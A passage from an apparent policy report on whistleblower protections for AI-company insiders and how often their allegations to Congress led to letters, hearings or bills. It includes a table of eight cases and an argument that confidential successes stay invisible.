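The dismissed researchers would probably have little protection for sharing information with an outside safety group, even if the information revealed a serious danger. Neither California's main whistleblower laws nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists outside research organisations as recipients of protected reports, and the federal trade secret immunity does not cover reports to them.

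Casar called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but they say they gave no confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. If so, a whistleblower claim would be harder to make, because a court would need to find that they made some other report that the law protects.

They might have a stronger claim based on what they told OpenAI. If one of them warned a manager that the company was breaking the law, or that poor monitoring could lead to a catastrophe, California law could protect that warning. It is unclear whether any of them gave one.

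Sending the same information to Congress would not have guaranteed protection. The state attorney general would have been a safer choice under SB 53, and he was already investigating the breach.

### How often did allegations lead to action?

| Allegation | How it reached Congress | What members did | Company's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreements, 2024 | Letter to the SEC, with a copy to Grassley's office | Letters and a bill | Answered the Democratic senators |
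| Former AI company insiders, 2024 | Public testimony | Hearing | None found |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams on Meta, 2025 | Public testimony | Hearing and a later letter | Denial |
| Meta's virtual reality research, 2025 | Private submission through lawyers, then the press | Hearing | Denial |
| Meta's chatbots, 2025 | Press | Letters, hearing and a bill | Said it had removed the rules in question |
| Jacob Coxon on Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Public post | Public statements | Anthropic promised to keep testing |
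| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Company disclosures and published research | Letters and a hearing | Late and partial reply to Casar; none found to Hawley |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Press and public posts | Letter | Public denial, but no reply found |

In four of these eight cases, insiders or their lawyers gave evidence to Congress themselves. Three led to a hearing, and the fourth, the complaint about OpenAI's agreements, led to letters and a bill. All four led to some action, but this mostly reflects how people learn about cases, since a disclosure that staff read and closed would not be on the list.

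Members sent letters in five of the eight cases and held hearings in five. No committee appears to have published internal documents that an AI company gave it in response. The most revealing documents, such as those about Meta's research, came from insiders. None of the cases appears to have led to a federal law, although the bills that followed could still pass or be reintroduced in the next Congress.

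Press reports about Meta's chatbots led to as much congressional activity as the documents that Meta's researchers submitted through lawyers. But the researchers could explain their documents to staff before the hearing, while members who rely on a news story can only ask the company about what the story left out.

Members also acted on allegations about companies based outside their own states. Grassley represents Iowa, Hawley Missouri and Casar part of Texas, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based in California.

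### Why are confidential successes missing?

A confidential disclosure can succeed without the public knowing. Staff may raise the source's concern in a private briefing, and the company may fix the problem without announcing it. If staff write a public letter instead, they may word it broadly to hide that they have a source, which also hides the source from anyone who later reads the letter to see whether whistleblowing works.

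The source and the member of Congress both have little reason to correct the record. The source would give up her confidentiality, and a member who publicly credited her help might scare off future sources. The company also has no reason to announce that one of its employees was right.

Hawley's letter shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a private report contributed to an inquiry. He attributed his inquiry to "new, disturbing evidence", as quoted in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), and cited the published assessment by METR and Redwood. That assessment may have been all he needed, but if an OpenAI employee had secretly helped his staff choose the 16 questions, he would have had good reason to send the same letter.

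The public cases therefore overrepresent people who accepted publicity or could not avoid it. An engineer who wants her identity kept confidential cannot use these cases to judge how likely she is to succeed or how likely her employer is to find out.
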